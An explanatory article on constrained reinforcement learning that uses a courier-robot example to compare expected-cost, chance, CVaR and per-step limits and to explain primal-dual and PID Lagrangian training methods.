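# How reinforcement learning agents satisfy constraints over long horizons

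## What does it mean for a learning agent to keep a constraint over many decisions?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a program, learns by trial and error to collect reward. Its best-known successes, in games such as Go and StarCraft, came from agents whose only aim was to increase their total reward. Many practical agents must also respect limits. A running robot must not overload its joints, and a cooling system must stay stable while it saves energy. Constrained reinforcement learning studies agents that pursue reward while keeping a separate quantity, called the cost, within a limit. The limit usually applies to the total cost over hundreds or thousands of decisions, so a single decision rarely shows whether the agent is keeping it.

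Researchers describe such tasks with a Markov decision process, or MDP. At each step the agent is in some state (where it is, what its sensors read) and chooses an action. The environment returns a reward and moves the agent to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. A policy is the rule, possibly random, that the agent uses to choose an action in each state. An episode is one run of the task, and the horizon H is the number of decisions in the episode that count toward total reward and cost. If a task has no natural end, later steps are given less weight using a discount factor γ, a number below 1, so that a reward t steps ahead has weight γ^t. These weights add up to 1/(1−γ), which is roughly how many steps matter, so γ = 0.99 corresponds to about a hundred steps and γ = 0.999 to about a thousand.

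### The constrained problem

A constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, adds a cost signal and a budget d. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, give the standard form. Write R(π) for the expected total reward of a policy π, and C(π) for its expected total cost. The problem is then to

maximise R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d.

Both totals are summed over the H steps of an episode, or over an endless run with discounting. A task with several costs has a budget for each, and a policy that stays within every budget is called feasible. Some papers instead state the constraint as a second reward whose total must stay above a threshold, which is equivalent with the sign reversed.

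Suppose a courier robot makes one delivery per trip and can take either of two routes. The fast route, through a crowded square, has a reward of 10 and a cost of 4. The slow route, around the back, has a reward of 6 and a cost of 1. Each unit of cost is one pedestrian passed too closely, and the budget is 2 per trip. A real trip involves hundreds of steering decisions, but these figures are totals over all of them, so the robot chooses only the route.

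The budget limits the expected cost per trip. A single trip on the fast route still costs 4, whatever the average over trips is. Stricter constraints limit the cost of each trip or each step.

### Why cost stays apart from reward

A designer could skip the budget and subtract a fixed penalty for cost from the reward. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which announced a set of test environments for constrained agents, shows the problem with this approach using the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If trips pay well enough, reckless driving is profitable, and OpenAI had already seen unconstrained agents behave this way. The designer has an acceptable collision rate in mind but has to choose a fine. In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer chooses the rate instead, and training adjusts the fine until the car meets that rate.

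In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the paper behind that release, Ray, Achiam and Amodei make the objection more precise by arguing that nobody can compute the right penalty from the desired level of safety before training. A penalty that is too small produces an unsafe agent, and one that is too large may keep the agent from learning anything. They also conjecture that a separate cost transfers better between tasks. For example, a cost for striking a human still applies when the agent switches to assembling a different product, but the reward for assembling the first product is of little use.

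They also address a serious criticism. Somebody still has to write the cost function, and a mistake there makes the agent unsafe, so constraints may only move the problem of stating what people want from the reward function to the cost function. They answer that the techniques for learning rewards from human judgements also work for learning costs. That is reasonable, but the criticism still applies, because any guarantee about a CMDP covers only the cost as someone wrote it down.

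### No fixed penalty gives the courier its best policy

A fixed penalty is hard to guess, and in some problems, including the courier's, there is no right value.

Let p be the probability that the robot takes the fast route. Its expected reward is 6 + 4p and its expected cost is 1 + 3p. The budget requires 1 + 3p ≤ 2, so p can be at most 1/3. Since reward rises with p, the best policy takes the fast route one time in three. Its average reward is 7.33, compared with 6 for a robot that always takes the slow route.

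Suppose the designer replaces the budget with a penalty of λ per unit of cost. The fast route is then worth 10 − 4λ and the slow route 6 − λ, which are equal at λ = 4/3.

| Policy | Reward | Cost | Within budget? | Net at price 1 | Net at price 4/3 | Net at price 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always slow | 6 | 1 | Yes | 5 | 4.67 | 4 |
| Fast one time in three | 7.33 | 2 | Yes | 5.33 | 4.67 | 3.33 |
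| Always fast | 10 | 4 | No | 6 | 4.67 | 2 |

When the penalty per unit of cost is below 4/3, the robot always goes fast and incurs a cost of 4, twice the budget; when it is above 4/3, the robot always goes slow and incurs a cost of 1, half the budget. No penalty on either side of 4/3 produces a cost of exactly 2. At 4/3 every policy ties, so the penalized reward doesn't distinguish the best policy within the budget from always going fast.

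Csaba Szepesvári's essay *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) uses the term "scalarization fallacy" for the belief that, once you know the best weight to put on cost, you can fold cost into the reward and solve an ordinary MDP. An ordinary MDP always has a deterministic optimal policy, one that never randomises, but a constrained MDP may not. With the right weight, the constrained optimum ties with many other policies, and a solver that returns one of the others has not solved the constrained problem. Szepesvári compares this to rock-paper-scissors, where every strategy wins equally often against an opponent who plays uniformly at random, but only uniform random play can't be exploited. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) gives an example in which the optimal policy takes one action with probability 2/3. It points out that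 methods that repeatedly solve the weighted problem can miss this policy because they tend to return deterministic ones.

Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2023) point out in *ReLOAD* that a single combined reward still comes close to the right answer when the threshold is near the highest or lowest attainable value, because one signal then dominates. With a budget of 4 the courier can simply go fast, and with a budget of 1 it can only go slow. The problem arises with budgets in between, where the courier has a real choice to make.

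The problem also arises in ordinary tasks. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes a monitoring robot that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible at a base between them. From the base it can go to either region; from a region it can stay or return to the base. Choosing between the two actions with equal probability is optimal, because the robot then spends exactly a third of its time in each place. A deterministic policy that looks only at the current state always leaves the base in the same direction, so it cannot keep monitoring both regions. No fixed weighting of the rewards for being in each place ensures that the robot learns to monitor both.

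Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that maximising the expected total of a single reward can express all goals and purposes. Szepesvári concludes that the hypothesis is too narrow for problems with constraints of this kind. Moskovitz and colleagues argue that one reward signal can suffice if it changes during training, as it does when an algorithm keeps adjusting the penalty for violating the constraint.

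### The best behaviour in one state depends on the others

Besides randomising, the two kinds of problem differ in a way that matters more as the horizon grows. In an ordinary MDP, one policy is best from every starting state, so an agent can plan backwards from the end, choosing the best continuation at each point. This no longer holds when one budget is shared across the whole task.

The correct behaviour in one state can depend on how often episodes begin in another, as Szepesvári shows with an example that has two states, left and right, and counts only the immediate step. An agent in the left state can stay, which earns nothing, or move right, which earns a reward of 1 but scores −1 on a second signal that must average at least zero across episodes. An agent that starts in the right state scores +1 on both signals. If a quarter of episodes start on the right, their +1 scores on the second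 signal offset enough −1 scores for the agent to move right from the left state one time in three. If every episode starts on the left, nothing offsets the −1 scores, so the agent must never move.

Because of the same dependence, the best policy for a long episode in a CMDP may not be the best policy for the steps that remain partway through. Liu, Li and Yang (2026) ran into this problem in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* when they tried to adapt a standard proof for ordinary MDPs, which requires the optimal policy to be optimal from every step onwards.

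### Altman's linear program

Eitan Altman's 1999 book on constrained MDPs, the standard reference, sets out a way of solving the problem exactly when one knows how the environment behaves. The idea is to stop searching over policies and to search over how often the agent does each thing. The occupancy measure x(s,a) is the discounted share of time that the agent spends taking action a in state s:

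x(s,a) = (1−γ) Σₜ γ^t Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a).

The factor 1−γ makes the shares add up to 1. Total reward is a sum of shares times rewards, divided by 1−γ, and total cost works the same way. Both are therefore linear in x, and the CMDP becomes a linear program, a type of problem for which fast and reliable solvers exist:

maximise Σ x(s,a) r(s,a)

subject to Σ x(s,a) c(s,a) ≤ (1−γ) d,

Σₐ x(s,a) = (1−γ) ρ(s) + γ Σ x(s′,a′) P(s | s′,a′) for every state s,

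and x(s,a) ≥ 0.

Here r and c are the reward and cost of an action in a state, ρ(s) is the probability of starting in state s, and P(s | s′,a′) is the probability of moving to s after action a′ in state s′. Sums without a subscript run over all state-action pairs. The second line is the budget constraint, and the third ensures that the agent is in a state only as often as it starts or arrives there. Once a solver has found x, the policy is to take action a in state s with probability x(s,a) / Σₐ x(s,a).

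Szepesvári also proves that for any policy, even one that depends on the entire history of the episode, there is a policy that depends only on the current state and has the same occupancy measure. An agent that can randomise therefore needs no memory to be optimal in a CMDP.

The courier makes one decision per trip, so γ is 0 and the program has two unknowns, x(fast) and x(slow). The goal is to maximize 10x(fast) + 6x(slow) subject to x(fast) + x(slow) = 1 and 4x(fast) + x(slow) ≤ 2. The solution is x(fast) = 1/3 and x(slow) = 2/3. Geometrically, the possible policies form a line segment from "always slow" to "always fast", and a linear objective always reaches its maximum at an end of the segment. The budget cuts the segment a third of the way from the slow end, and the best policy lies at this new end point.

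The same picture shows why a CMDP requires so little randomness. Each constraint makes one cut, and each cut adds at most one action to those the policy uses. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves that, for a broad class of problems with M constraints, including some with infinitely many states, some optimal policy uses at most M more actions than a deterministic one. For example, an agent with one budget and a million states needs to randomize in at most one state.

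The program also shows that the critical price is the value of one more unit of budget. If the courier's budget rose from 2 to 3, its best reward would rise from 7.33 to 8.67, a gain of 4/3. The critical price measures this trade-off correctly, but it fails as a fixed penalty because it does not determine how much budget the robot should trade for reward.

Some engineers would rather avoid randomness. Szepesvári notes that letting chance decide what a customer sees or how a car behaves raises questions of accountability and explanation. Without randomness, however, the courier falls back to the slow route and loses 1.33 per trip, and in general the computation becomes much harder. Deciding whether any deterministic policy meets a set of constraints is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case in reasonable time. The proof takes the classic problem of finding a tour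 that visits every point of a network once and restates it as a CMDP. The agent receives a reward of 1 each time it leaves a chosen starting point, and two constraints fix its total at the value a full tour would produce, so finding a feasible deterministic policy amounts to finding the tour.

Altman's program requires the transition probabilities P and one variable for every pair of state and action. A learning agent starts without the probabilities, and a robot with cameras has far too many states to list. The program is therefore mainly useful as a definition of the right answer, which one can use to judge methods that learn from experience.

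### Feasibility and room for manoeuvre

A budget may be impossible to meet. With a single constraint the check is simple: find the policy with the lowest expected cost, which is an ordinary MDP with cost in place of reward, and compare that cost with the budget. The difference is the Slater constant, which Liu and colleagues define as

ζ = max over π of (d − C(π)).

The courier's lowest-cost policy is always to go slow, so ζ = 2 − 1 = 1. If ζ is negative, no policy is feasible. If ζ is zero, only the lowest-cost policies are feasible, and the agent has no room to explore or make errors. With a budget of 1.1, the courier would have ζ = 0.1. It could then take the fast route at most one time in thirty, and an error of 0.1 in its estimate of the slow route's cost would use up the whole margin.

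The Slater constant ζ also limits how large the optimal Lagrange multiplier, the weight on the constraint, can be. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur et al., 2024) uses the fact that this multiplier is at most H/ζ when the reward per step is at most 1. A longer horizon H or a tighter budget raises this bound, so training has a wider range of multipliers to search.

A learner works from estimates, so we also have to decide how closely it must keep to the budget. Liu and colleagues distinguish two standards, both of which require the learned policy's expected reward to be within a small ε of the best feasible policy's. Relaxed feasibility allows an expected cost of up to d + ε, while strict feasibility allows no more than d. With ε = 0.1, the courier meets the relaxed standard if it takes the fast route between 30.8% and 36.7% of the time, and the strict standard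 only if it does so between 30.8% and 33.3% of the time.

### Safe after learning and safe during learning

Even the strict standard applies only to the finished policy. During learning, the agent follows a sequence of policies, π₁ to π_K, one for each of K episodes. Safety after learning requires C(π) ≤ d for the final policy π, while safety during learning requires C(πₖ) ≤ d for every k, including the first episodes, when the agent has learned the least.

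If all training takes place in a simulator, the weaker demand may be enough, because a simulated collision hurts nobody. Ray and colleagues expected training to move into the real world, where failed attempts do harm, because complex systems, especially ones that involve people, are hard to simulate. They also observed that the CMDP defines which policies are feasible but gives no method for keeping to them while learning.

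An agent can fully meet one of these two demands while failing the other. Many theoretical guarantees apply to a mixture policy, which draws one of several policies at random at the start of an episode and follows it throughout. Suppose the courier trains with the "always fast" policy in every third episode and "always slow" in the rest. A mixture drawn evenly from this history goes fast one time in three, costs 2 and earns 7.33, so it is the optimal policy. Yet in a third of its training episodes the courier followed a policy that cost twice the budget. Müller and colleagues make the same point about cars, arguing that driving too cautiously in one episode does not make up for hitting a wall in the one before.

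How hard the stronger demand is to meet depends on what the agent knows beforehand. A courier that knows nothing about either route may break the budget on its first trip by trying the fast one. If it knows that the slow route costs 1 and that no trip can cost more than 4, it can try the fast route with probability 1/3 from the first day and keep its expected cost within 2 while it learns.

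## What does a limit on average cost leave unprotected when the horizon is long?

Because the courier's budget applies only to the average trip, its best policy goes over budget on one trip in three. That excess is small, but a limit on the average also permits much larger ones. Suppose 5% of an agent's episodes cost 400 and the rest cost nothing. The average is 20, so the agent meets a budget of 25, although one episode in twenty costs sixteen times that budget. Hou, Chen and Rui (2026) give the general case in *BCPPO*: if 5% of episodes cost L and the rest cost nothing, the agent is within budget whenever 0.05L is no more than the budget. With a budget of 25, L can be as high as 500.

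A limit on average cost also restricts how often very costly episodes can occur. If the cost C of one episode is never negative and its average is at most d, Markov's inequality gives P(C ≥ x) ≤ d/x. With d = 25, at most 6.25% of episodes can cost 400 or more. But an agent can double the cost of its bad episodes and still meet the limit if it halves how often they happen. That trade-off makes sense when the cost is money. It is harder to defend for a power grid, where one long blackout is far worse than a hundred flickers, unless the cost function reflects that difference.

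Averages can also hide small, constant violations. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023) point out in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* that an expected-cost limit allows a violation in every episode, provided the total stays under the threshold. On the slow route, the courier passes one pedestrian too closely on every trip and uses only half its budget.

Trained agents show the same pattern. In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) ran each trained policy for 100 episodes on simulated navigation tasks, with 1,000 steps per episode and a budget of 25. On one task, constrained policy optimization, a standard method, averaged a cost of 19, within budget, but its worst tenth of episodes averaged 139. On another task, a method that penalises predicted tail costs averaged 20, but its worst tenth averaged 204. A tenth of 204 is about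 20, so practically all of that agent's cost came from those episodes.

### Stricter ways to state a limit

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven ways of writing a safety constraint. The formulations differ mainly in whether the limit applies to the whole episode or to each step, and in whether it must hold on average, with high probability or always.

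A chance constraint limits how often an episode goes over budget:

P(C > d) ≤ δ.

A common variant limits the probability that the agent enters an unsafe state at any step of the episode. The tail example satisfies a chance constraint with δ = 10%, because only 5% of its episodes exceed the budget. It would still do so if those episodes cost a million each, since a chance constraint limits how often episodes exceed the budget, not by how much.

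Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, takes severity into account and is not among the survey's seven forms. It is the average cost of the worst share α of episodes. If F⁻¹(u) is the cost that a share u of episodes stays within, then

CVaR_α(C) = (1/α) ∫ F⁻¹(u) du, with u running from 1 − α to 1,

and the constraint is CVaR_α(C) ≤ d. To estimate it for α = 10%, one can run 100 episodes and average the ten most expensive. In the tail example, half of the worst tenth costs 400 and half costs nothing, so the CVaR is 200, eight times the budget. Some papers, including that of Hou and colleagues, label CVaR by the share of episodes outside the tail, so their 0.95 refers to the worst 5%.

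An almost-sure limit requires an episode's total cost C to stay within the budget d with probability 1. McMahan and Zhu (2023), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, study a limit that requires the running total to stay within budget at every moment. The two limits are equivalent when costs are never negative. They can differ when a car can refuel, because refueling is a negative cost and the car might run out of fuel halfway but still finish with a total within budget.

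A per-step limit applies to each decision separately. It requires P(cₜ ≤ dₜ) = 1 for every step t, where cₜ is the cost at that step and dₜ is the threshold. The threshold may change over time, as a speed limit does along a road. A weaker version limits only the expected cost at each step.

The table applies these limits to the courier, with δ and α both at 10%.

| Limit | Condition | How often the courier may go fast | Best average reward |
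|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | E[C] ≤ 2 | 1 trip in 3 | 7.33 |
| Chance | P(C > 2) ≤ 0.1 | 1 trip in 10 | 6.40 |
| CVaR | CVaR₀.₁(C) ≤ 2 | 1 trip in 30 | 6.13 |
| Almost sure | P(C ≤ 2) = 1 | Never | 6.00 |
| Per step | cₜ = 0 at every step | Neither route qualifies | None |

For the same budget, an almost-sure limit implies the CVaR limit, because the average of the worst tenth of episodes cannot exceed the maximum. The CVaR limit implies the expected-cost limit, because the overall average cannot exceed the average of the worst tenth. It also implies the chance constraint with δ = α, because if more than a tenth of episodes went over budget, the worst tenth would average more than the budget. The reverse implications do not hold. The chance constraint and the expected-cost limit do not imply each other. An agent that incurs a cost of 1,000 in 5% of episodes meets the 10% chance constraint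 but breaks the expected-cost limit, with an average of 50. An agent that incurs a cost of 26 in 90% of episodes meets the expected-cost limit, with an average of 23.4, but goes over budget in all of those episodes.

Wachi and colleagues also show that an almost-sure limit on total cost is equivalent to a per-step limit whose threshold is the remaining budget. For example, an agent with a budget of 25 that has already spent 20 can spend at most 5 on its next step. They make a similar argument for expected costs. The thresholds have to depend on past spending. With a budget of 1 over two steps, an agent may spend 1 on either step, but any fixed pair of thresholds that permits both choices also permits spending 1 on each step, for a total of 2.

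A guarantee that holds "with high probability" isn't always a chance constraint. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) guarantees that, with high probability over the randomness of the learning process, every policy the agent runs has an expected cost within budget. Individual episodes may still exceed that budget.

### Small risks add up over many steps

A per-step limit that holds with certainty also holds over any horizon, but one that holds with 99.9% probability does not. If each step has an independent 0.1% chance of a violation, the chance of at least one in 1,000 steps is

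1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

If steps are independent, keeping the chance of a violation in a 1,000-step episode to 1% requires a per-step chance of 1 − 0.99^(1/1000), or about 0.001%. In *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods*, Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues (2019) define a safe policy as one that is likely to stay in the safe set for the whole run. They note that this is stricter than an earlier definition that considered each step separately.

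Real steps are rarely independent. A robot that has strayed among obstacles at one step is probably still there at the next. If the chance of a violation is still 0.1% at each of 1,000 steps, the chance that an episode contains any violation depends on how violations are spread across episodes. At one extreme, one episode in a thousand violates the constraint at every step and the rest never do, so the chance is 0.1%. At the other, every episode contains exactly one violation, at a random step, so the chance is 100%. The expected number of violations per episode is 1 in both cases, and also in the independent case, so an expected-cost limit that allows one of the three allows them all.

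Tetteh and Fleming found bunching in their highest-cost navigation episodes, where violations accumulated over a substantial part of the run. Bunching lowers the share of episodes with any violation, but makes the episodes that do have violations worse.

Without independence, a guarantee can still use Boole's inequality, by which the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances. If the chance of a violation at each of H steps is at most δ/H, the chance of any violation in the episode is therefore at most δ, however the steps depend on each other. For a 1% limit over 1,000 steps, the per-step limit is again 0.001%, so assuming independence barely loosens it in this case.

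The sum of the separate chances is also the expected number of violations. If each violation costs 1 and there is no discounting, an expected-cost budget of δ thus guarantees a chance constraint of δ. The budget can be stricter than necessary, because a policy that rarely fails but fails for many steps at a time may exceed it while satisfying the chance constraint. Chen and colleagues bound the reward lost to this extra strictness by about λδ for long horizons, where λ is the optimal Lagrange multiplier for the tightened budget. The bound is therefore small where safety requires giving up little reward. They add that λ depends on δ, so a stricter guarantee doesn't necessarily reduce the loss.

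### Discounting hides late violations

The calculations so far count every step equally, but many methods discount costs as well as rewards. At γ = 0.99, a violation at step 500 has 0.66% of the weight of one at step 0 (0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0066).

This affects current practice. The algorithms that Tetteh and Fleming tested train their value estimates on discounted totals, but the test counts all 1,000 steps equally. They report a discount factor of 0.99 for both reward and cost in their own method, so the second half of an episode gets less than 1% of the weight in its cost estimates.

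Paternain and colleagues explain that discounting is equivalent to running a task that stops at random, with probability 1 − γ after each step. With γ = 0.99, a discounted cost limit therefore suits a task that lasts about a hundred steps on average and could end at any time, but it poorly describes a delivery that always takes a thousand steps.

A discounted budget can still guarantee safety over a fixed horizon if it is small enough. Suppose each step costs 0 or 1, steps run from 0 to H − 1, and the expected discounted cost is at most d. Any episode with a violation in those H steps has a discounted cost of at least γ^(H−1), the weight of the last step. The expected cost is therefore at least γ^(H−1) times the probability of such an episode, which gives

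P(any violation within H steps) ≤ d / γ^(H−1).

Paternain and colleagues prove the same bound in terms of time spent in a safe set. The next table shows the largest budget that guarantees at most a 1% chance of any violation.

| Discount factor γ | Horizon H | Largest d for a 1% guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.0037 |
| 0.99 | 500 | 0.00007 |
| 0.99 | 1,000 | 0.0000004 |
| 0.999 | 500 | 0.0061 |
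| 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.0037 |
| 1 (no discounting) | Any | 0.01 |

The bound cannot be improved without knowing more about the policy. An agent that satisfies the constraint for 499 steps and violates it at step 500 in 1% of episodes has a discounted cost of exactly 0.01 × 0.99⁴⁹⁹. If it violated the constraint at step 500 in every episode, its discounted cost would still be under 0.007.

Such a small budget restricts early violations far more than intended. At γ = 0.99 and H = 500, it permits a violation at the first step in at most about one episode in 15,000, although the target was one in 100. There may be no policy that meets this budget. Paternain and colleagues guarantee that one exists if some policy's chance of ever leaving the safe set is at most γ^(H−1)(1−γ)δ, an even stricter limit of about one in 1.5 million here. Raising γ to 0.999 loosens the budget about ninetyfold, so a designer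 who wants a guarantee over 500 steps does better to lengthen the effective horizon by raising γ than to shrink the budget.

### Why researchers still use expected cost

Expected cost remains the standard form largely because it is much easier to optimise. For any fixed λ, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can maximise reward minus λ times cost. Paternain and colleagues prove that if rewards are bounded and some policy keeps cost strictly below the limit, the best choice of λ gives exactly the optimal value of the constrained problem. That λ does not by itself determine the optimal policy, as the courier's tie at 4/3 showed. Finding it is a convex problem with one unknown per constraint. With neural networks, the value is only approximate, and the bound on the error grows in proportion to 1/(1−γ), so it is ten times larger at γ = 0.999 than at 0.99.

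The stricter forms lose much of this convenience. Chen and colleagues had to derive a formula for how the probability of staying safe changes with the policy's parameters before they could use standard gradient methods. For CVaR, only the worst episodes in a batch contribute to the gradient, and Hou and colleagues note that the gradient's noise can grow in proportion to 1/α. Using the worst 1% instead of the worst 10% can thus make the gradient ten times noisier. Chemingui, Fan and colleagues (2026) add in *SteinGate* that the distribution of costs shifts with every policy update, so the agent has few samples of rare events and these soon go out of date.

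McMahan and Zhu show that finding the best policy under an almost-sure cost limit is NP-hard, even when the environment is fully known. This is because the knapsack problem, in which one packs the most valuable items that fit within a weight limit, is a special case. Each step offers one item, with its value as reward and its weight as cost. With two or more constraints, even finding a feasible policy is NP-hard. Compared with an expected-cost limit, an almost-sure limit also requires the agent to keep track of its accumulated cost, but removes the need to randomise.

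The best reward under an almost-sure limit can also jump when the budget changes slightly. The courier earns 6 for any budget from 1 to just under 4, and 10 once the budget reaches 4. Under an expected-cost limit, its reward rises steadily over the same range.

These results describe the worst case. McMahan and Zhu also give efficient algorithms for problems where costs need only a few digits of precision, and for problems with moderate costs where a slight overshoot is acceptable. Two surveys disagree about how hard per-step limits are. Wachi and colleagues consider them easier to handle than limits on totals, and list algorithms with proofs of safety during training. Kushwaha and colleagues consider them significantly harder, because the agent must stay safe at every step however random events turn out. Both can be right, because checking a per-step limit takes a single observation, but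 guaranteeing it requires knowing in advance what an action might do.

A stricter limit may also reduce reward by more than anyone will accept. Tetteh and Fleming tried four families of stricter methods on a navigation task with many hazards. As they tightened the constraints, reward fell towards zero while the worst tenth of episodes still had costs above about 130. On simulated running tasks with a speed limit, several methods kept the worst tenth within the cost limit and still earned high reward. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the results differ because of how often an agent can produce episodes that are both safe and rewarding. The evidence is limited, since most results are based on three training runs and every success came from one kind of task. The navigation failures also don't prove that no good policy exists for that task.

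### Which harms suit which limit

An expected-cost limit suits harms that add up across episodes, where a surplus in one episode can offset an overrun in another, such as electricity bills, advertising budgets and routine wear on machinery. But as McMahan and Zhu observe, a car cannot run on expected fuel, so a fixed supply within a single run, such as a tank of fuel or a battery's charge, needs a limit that holds at every moment.

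When a failure ends the run, as with a crashed spacecraft, a fallen robot or a bankrupt fund, it is natural to limit the probability of failure. Kushwaha and colleagues note that a limit on expected cost can express this too, with a cost of 1 on entering a failed state and 0 otherwise. Since the failure can happen only once, the expected undiscounted cost equals the probability of failure, and a budget of 0.01 allows at most a 1% chance of it. With discounting, later failures count for less, so the expected cost understates the probability of failure.

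CVaR is a better fit when bad outcomes vary widely in size, as with investment losses, supply chain shortages or rare but severe side effects of a treatment. Per-step limits suit physical thresholds where a single breach causes harm, such as the torque on a robot's joint, the pressure in a reactor or the dose in a single treatment. Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering*, judge constraints in expectation "typically insufficient for most engineering systems", because chemical plants usually must stay within their limits at every step, both in training and in operation.

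Many systems face several of these harms at once and need more than one kind of limit. *Enabling Safety-Critical Wireless Communications via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a controller that handles immediate physical safety separately and uses Lagrange multipliers only for cumulative limits on resources.

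## How are policies trained to stay within a budget?

The standard methods for keeping an agent's expected cost within a budget date from 2017 to 2022 and still serve as baselines. They differ mainly in how they set the weight of the penalty on cost. Some adjust it gradually, some recompute it for every update, and some fix it in advance. Work from 2025 and 2026 mostly aims to keep agents closer to the budget during training.

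### Adjusting the price as training goes on

The primal-dual method repeats two steps. It first improves the policy π at the current price λ, with R(π) − λC(π) as the quantity to maximise. It then measures the policy's cost and adjusts the price:

λ ← max(0, λ + α(C(π) − d)).

The price rises when cost is over budget and falls when it is under, and the step size α determines how fast.

Suppose the courier starts with λ = 0 and α = 0.5, and in each round of training takes whichever route is better at the current λ. The fast route exceeds the budget by 2, so a round on it raises λ by 1. The slow route is 1 under budget, so a round on it lowers λ by 0.5.

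| Round | λ | Route | Cost | Next λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Fast | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | Fast | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | Slow | 1 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 1.5 | Slow | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | Fast | 4 | 2 |
| 6 | 2 | Slow | 1 | 1.5 |

From the second round on, λ repeats the cycle 1, 2, 1.5 and the robot goes fast, slow, slow. Over each cycle the average cost is exactly 2 and the average reward is 7.33, the same as for the best policy. But the robot never follows that policy. In every round it is either well over budget or too cautious.

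The average cost approaches the budget because λ is a running total of the excess. Unless the rule has kept λ from going below zero, its value after K rounds is its starting value plus α times the sum of C − d over those rounds. So if λ stays within a fixed range, the average excess must shrink towards zero as K grows, even if the cost varies widely between rounds.

A smaller step size keeps λ closer to the critical value of 4/3, but the robot switches routes just as often. With α = 0.05, λ ends up cycling through 1.3, 1.4 and 1.35, and the robot still takes the fast route once and then the slow route twice. It also spends its first 14 rounds on the fast route before λ passes 4/3, compared with two rounds at α = 0.5.

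A mixture that chooses evenly among the policies from one cycle is optimal, but deploying only the last policy produces a robot that always goes fast or always goes slow. Some theoretical methods add a regularising term that makes the last policy settle.

With neural networks, the first step only partly improves the policy. *SGPC* (2026) describes the usual version for algorithms that reuse stored experience. A network called the reward critic estimates the future reward from a given state and action, and another called the cost critic estimates the future cost. The policy network then learns to choose actions for which the reward estimate minus λ times the cost estimate is high. Engineers can add this method to most standard algorithms. For example, adding it to PPO and SAC gives PPO-Lag and SAC-Lag, where "Lag" refers to the Lagrange multiplier λ.

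### Damping the swings

Gradual policy updates don't remove the oscillation. Suppose the courier's probability p of going fast changes at a rate equal to the slope of R − λC, which is 4 − 3λ. Then p rises while λ is below 4/3, and λ rises while p is above 1/3. By the time p has come back down to 1/3, λ is at its peak, so p keeps falling. Combining the two rules gives

p″ = −9α(p − 1/3),

where p″ is the acceleration of p. This is the equation of a weight on a spring without friction, which swings for ever.

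Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, found the same pattern in neural network agents, with λ lagging a quarter of a cycle behind cost. They recognised the standard update as integral control, in which a controller responds only to the accumulated error. Engineers usually combine it with two other terms to make a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, so Stooke and colleagues did the same for λ. After each measurement of cost C, their rule computes

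excess: e = C − d

accumulated excess: I ← max(0, I + e)

recent rise: r = max(0, C − previous C)

price: λ = max(0, K_P e + K_I I + K_D r).

The constants K_P, K_I and K_D set the strength of each term. When K_P and K_D are zero, this is essentially the ordinary rule with step size K_I.

The proportional term K_P e damps the swings because it responds to the current excess. When cost starts to fall, this part of the price falls immediately, so the policy is under less pressure by the time it reaches the budget. In the courier's equation it works like friction:

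p″ = −9K_I(p − 1/3) − 9K_P p′,

where p′ is the speed at which p is changing. The extra term always opposes the motion and vanishes when p is still, so it leaves the resting point unchanged.

For a version with separate updates, suppose λ has reached 4/3 and something then pushes p up to 1/2, making the expected cost 2.5. Each update changes p by 0.1 times the slope, and K_I is 0.5. The next table shows the expected cost with and without a proportional term.

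| Update | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost with K_P = 0 | 2.50 | 2.28 | 1.93 | 1.61 | 1.47 | 1.57 | 1.86 | 2.22 | 2.47 | 2.52 |
| Cost with K_P = 0.5 | 2.50 | 2.05 | 1.78 | 1.73 | 1.82 | 1.96 | 2.05 | 2.08 | 2.06 | 2.02 |

Without the proportional term, the cost returns to near 2.5 after about nine updates and the cycle repeats. Adding the term shrinks the swings by about a quarter per update, and p settles at 1/3. The robot never reached this randomised policy when it always chose the better route.

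The derivative term K_D r raises the penalty as soon as cost starts to rise, even if cost is still within budget. It is zero when cost falls, so it never slows the return to budget.

Stooke and colleagues tested the controller on Safety Gym tasks in which robots, ranging from a point to a four-legged machine with 12 joints, move around an arena for 1,000 steps while avoiding hazards. On one of the harder tasks, the plain method oscillated at all four budgets they tried. A proportional term damped the swings, and the derivative term removed the initial overshoot. A much larger K_I also stopped the cost from oscillating, but λ then jumped between extremes and the agent earned less reward. With the proportional term, the agent could combine high reward with low total violation to a degree that the plain method didn't reach at any setting of K_I.

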